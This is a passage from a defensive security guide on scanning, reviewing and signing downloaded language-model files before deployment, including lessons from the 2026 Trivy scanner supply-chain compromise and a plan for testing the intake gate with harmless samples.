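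The company then needs to run an ordinary test of the converted model's answers. After that, it signs the finished folder, including the template and configuration, and puts it in the internal registry, the only place production systems can load a model from.

The registry entry should let someone reconstruct the decision a year later. It contains the source and revision, the hashes before and after conversion, the scanners' versions and settings, their full output and the reviewer's reasons. It also lists the systems that use the model, so the company can withdraw it quickly. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), a position paper, proposes a similar gate that checks signed claims about a model and produces auditable decisions. It leaves the full experiment for later work.

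### When to scan again

The three scans McRee recommends come from advice by Protect AI, the developer of ModelScan. The scan before loading protects the people and machines that will work on the model, the one after training checks for attacks that have compromised the new model, and the one before deployment checks for changes made in storage. Protect AI suggests building the command into the automated process, and says a scan takes seconds for most models and less than a few minutes for some of the largest.

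The scan after training is necessary if the shipping company trains Harbour-3B further, because training produces a new file. Before deployment, checking the signature is faster than scanning again. It is also more reliable, because it detects any change to the file, whereas a scanner detects tampering only if it recognises what the attacker added. Scanning again before deployment is most useful if the scanner has changed since the last scan.

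Scanner updates should trigger new scans of files already in the registry. PickleScan 0.0.23 fixed flaws that Sonatype had used to get malicious files past earlier versions, so files that had passed an earlier version needed to be scanned again. The company should keep the original pickle in quarantine so that it can be rescanned. Converting it removed the code from the copy in production, but the company would learn from a later detection that the publisher had been dishonest and that the conversion machine had run malware.

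Package lists need checking most often, because new advisories can appear any day. A new revision from the publisher counts as a new artifact and goes through the whole gate.

### Choosing the tools

An organisation should start by finding at least one tool to read each format it accepts. A second tool for the same format should use a different method. Fickling uses an allowlist, so it complements ModelScan better than PickleScan does, because PickleScan, like ModelScan, relies partly on a denylist.

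| Part | Small team | Additions for a large company |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | ModelAudit; Fickling for pickles | Dynamic scanner; commercial model scanner |
| Loading code | Bandit and a human reader | Recorded run in a sandbox |
| Chat template | ModelAudit and a comparison with the original | A reviewed template for each model family |
| Packages | pip-audit and GuardDog | Internal package mirror; sandboxed installation |
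| Whole folder | ClamAV and a list of hashes | Automated policy and a model registry |

The tools in the small team's column are free. ModelAudit and Fickling together caught all 41 malicious models in Ali and Case's test, though 41 is a small sample. A team that refuses pickles can leave out Fickling and most of its review work. Some of ModelAudit's 44 scanners need optional components, so the team should run the tool's `doctor` command after installation. According to ModelAudit's documentation, the command lists unavailable scanners.

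A dynamic scanner is harder to maintain, because a model may run only with particular versions of its libraries. Ali and Case found it infeasible to build an environment for every model, partly because many models come without a list of their dependencies, so they kept five ready-made ones, each with fixed versions of a major framework. This suits a large company better than a team that downloads one model a month.

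Several companies sell scanners that could fill the remaining places:

- JFrog's *Scan Your ML Models* describes a command that scans local pickle, PyTorch, Keras and GGUF files, among others. It is a beta feature for customers with a licence for the company's model catalogue. The platform does not keep the results, so the gate has to save them.
- Palo Alto Networks advertises support for more than 35 formats and a response in under 200 milliseconds. The company has already scanned more than three million artifacts, so a fast response may sometimes be a stored result.
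- HiddenLayer's *Model Scanner* promises to find malware, tampering and backdoors. Given how poorly current methods detect backdoors in large models, a buyer should ask which kinds it has been tested on.

These are the vendors' own descriptions. Before paying for a new scanner, a company can run it alongside its existing tools for a month without acting on the results. It can then count the malicious or unacceptable files that only the new scanner caught, the scans it completed that the existing tools had left unfinished, and the false alarms it added.

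### Review takes more time than scanning

Scanning a typical model takes seconds or minutes of machine time, while a reviewer might need half an hour to understand a warning. In the Hugging Face search by Ali and Case, at least one of four static scanners flagged 5.6 per cent of harmless models. At that rate, a company that takes in 50 models a week would get about three false alarms, which would take an hour and a half to review. ModelAudit alone flagged 36 per cent of the harmless PickleBall files, a rate that would give the same company 18 false alarms and nine hours of review a week. The company should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on its own downloads before it decides how many scanners its reviewers can keep up with.

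Reviewers can save time by addressing the causes of alerts instead of reviewing each flagged file. Trail of Bits notes that after confirming that a file is safe, a user can add its imports to Fickling's allowlist, and the file will pass in future. Any other file that uses those imports will also pass, so the company should allowlist only functions that are harmless however a file uses them, which rules out `getattr`. Otherwise, it should approve the single file by its hash.

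The reviewer should not be the person who asked for the model. If the reviewer runs out of time, the model should stay in quarantine, because releasing it automatically after a deadline could let a malicious model through when reviewers are busy. Protect AI recommends asking a flagged model's creators why it contains unsafe code. This can clear up an honest mistake, but a malicious publisher can also give a plausible explanation, so the reviewer should not approve the model on that basis alone.

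The company can check whether reviewers still read the warnings carefully by occasionally putting a harmless test file in their queue. If they release it, the company probably needs fewer or better alarms, and adding another scanner would make the problem worse.

### When attackers compromise the scanner

Each scanner is also third-party software, and it opens files that may be malicious. Cisco's tests, described earlier, showed that malformed pickles can crash several popular scanners. Some scanner features add to the risk. ModelAudit doesn't normally load models, but its `--trust-loaders` option may do so when extracting metadata, and its documentation restricts the option to trusted files in isolated environments.

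Worse, the scanner itself could contain malware, as happened with two well-known tools between March and May 2026. Neither is a model scanner, but an intake gate might use one of them, Aqua Security's Trivy, to scan packages.

According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers stole a powerful access token from Trivy's automated build system in late February. Boost Security's *AquaSecurity's Trivy Supply Chain Compromise Incident Response Guide* (2026) adds that another security scanner had identified the weakness months earlier. Trivy's developers disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced their credentials, but not all at once. OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) explains that the attackers could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials.

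On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy and altered its GitHub Actions, which are ready-made steps that developers add to automated builds. Most developers refer to an Action by a version tag, such as 0.34.2. A tag is a label that can be moved to different code, and the attackers moved 76 of the main Action's 77 tags to malicious code. Builds that had used the same version for months began running malware, although their users had changed nothing. GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered tags.

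The malicious script was 204 lines long. The first half stole passwords and keys, and the second half was the genuine scanner, so users got a normal scan report.

One victim was the European Commission, which had received the compromised version through its normal updates. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers used this version to obtain a key to one of the Commission's cloud accounts on 19 March. The Commission's security centre received its first alerts five days later. The attackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, which included names, email addresses and messages. The data related to websites of up to 71 clients of the Commission's hosting service. The attackers had also searched for more keys with TruffleHog, the tool Hugging Face uses to warn people about exposed passwords.

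The theft led to further compromises. Checkmarx (2026), which makes security tools, believes attackers used credentials stolen through Trivy to enter its GitHub repositories. The attackers then added malware to the Action for KICS, Checkmarx's scanner for cloud configuration files. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, reports that they also compromised all 91 tags of a second Checkmarx Action. Trend Micro (2026) places the March attack on LiteLLM in the same campaign. Checkmarx found malware in more of its tools in April and May.

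The table shows how long some of the malicious versions were available. The times for KICS's Action come from Wiz's *KICS GitHub Action Compromised*, and those for Trivy's container images from Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026).

| Tool | What attackers replaced or added | Available in 2026 (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy Action | 76 of 77 tags | 19 March, 17:43, to 20 March, 05:40 |
| Trivy program | Version 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 to 21:42 |
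| Trivy images on Docker Hub | Three versions and the "latest" tag | Between 19 March, 18:24, and 23 March, 01:36 |
| KICS Action | 35 tags | 23 March, 12:58 to 16:50 |
| KICS image on Docker Hub | Several tags, including "latest" | 22 April, 12:31 to 12:59 |
| Checkmarx plugin for Jenkins | One new version | 9 May, 01:25, to 10 May, 08:47 |

### Protecting the gate from its own tools

The most effective protection against moved tags is to refer to a tool by the full hash of its code or container image. Boost Security lists Trivy images referenced by hash as unaffected, and Checkmarx says customers who used hashes published before the attacks were also unaffected.

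Fixing a version in this way only helps if the chosen version is clean, so the company also needs a policy for updates. A one-day wait would have avoided the malicious KICS image, which was available for 28 minutes, but not the Jenkins plugin, which was available for more than 31 hours. Waiting would not have protected against the moved tags, because they had old version numbers. Delaying a scanner's updates may also cause it to miss new attacks. A sensible compromise is to run the new version beside the old one for several days, on test files and in isolation, before relying on it.

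The company should also assume that a malicious scanner will eventually get through, and give it nothing to steal. A scan only needs to read files and write a report, so it can run without cloud keys, the signing key or permission to change the registry. A separate job can download models from private repositories, which requires a password, and another can sign the approved ones. The key stolen from the Commission gave the attackers management rights over its other cloud accounts, although CERT-EU found no sign that they had entered those accounts.

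Restricting the scanning machine's network access gives further protection. The malware in Trivy first tried to send the stolen data to a web address that resembled Aqua Security's. If that failed, it looked for a GitHub token and used it to publish the data in the victim's account. Allowing the machine to contact only approved addresses would have blocked the first attempt. The second might still have succeeded, but only if GitHub was an approved address and the malware found a token. Model scanners can usually work offline, as they did in eBay's benchmark. Package scanners may need access to an advisory database, in which case the company can allow only that address.

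Finally, each scan should run on a temporary machine. The malicious Trivy program installed a second program that kept running on developers' computers after the scan. Destroying a temporary machine after the scan would have removed the second program.

Attackers still target automated builds. Zorz (2026), in *Check your GitHub repos*, reports that a credential stealer ran in more than 1,800 GitHub repositories. This is a reason to be selective about adding scanners, because each one adds an update channel that an attacker could take over. A scanner that rarely finds anything may create more risk than it removes.

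### Testing the gate with harmless files

A gate can fail without anyone noticing, for example if an update changes the format of a scanner's report. The company can check for this by sending files with known results through the whole process:

| Sample | Expected result |
|---|---|
| An ordinary model in each accepted format | Clean |
| A pickle that prints a message when loaded | Flagged by static scanners |
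| The same pickle, renamed as a text file | Flagged by the same scanners |
| A pickle that ends halfway through | Held |
| A RAR archive | Unsupported |
| A list of packages that includes Transformers 5.1.0 | Flagged by pip-audit |
| A chat template with one added sentence | Flagged by the comparison |
| The EICAR file, a standard harmless test for antivirus programs | Flagged by ClamAV |

The best way to make the printing pickle is to alter a copy of a model that the scanner has already passed, because any difference between the two results must then come from the alteration. McRee tested ModelScan this way, but his altered copy read real credentials, which a routine test doesn't need to do. A dynamic scanner may pass the printing pickle, as ModelShield passed 16 such files, so the company should write down the expected result for each scanner.

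The shortened pickle tests how the gate handles a damaged file, a case that is easy to overlook. Lan and colleagues included ten damaged pickles in their benchmark. ModelScan did not finish scanning any of them, while ModelAudit and Fickling finished and reported only issues unrelated to malicious code. A gate that checked only for security warnings would have recorded all ten files as clean.

The company should also cause some failures deliberately. It can stop a scanner halfway through a file, remove an optional component or set the time limit to one second. In each case the file should stay in quarantine. Someone should try to load an unapproved model directly from the hub onto a production server, because the gate offers little protection if people can bypass it.

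Public collections provide harder samples. Lan and colleagues have published their benchmark with file hashes, scanner versions and the original output, so a company can run the same versions and check that its gate interprets the results in the same way. Cisco's pickle-fuzzer generates unusual files that might crash a scanner. Protect AI's *ScanMe / Models* shows the results for a public repository that a scanner should flag for several kinds of code execution. The company should treat such samples as live malware and give them only to static scanners on an isolated machine, since a test file may still do harm when loaded.

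These tests should run after every scanner update and at regular intervals in between. They show whether the gate handles known cases correctly, but they cannot be used to estimate its detection rate, because the company chose samples it already knew the scanners should catch.
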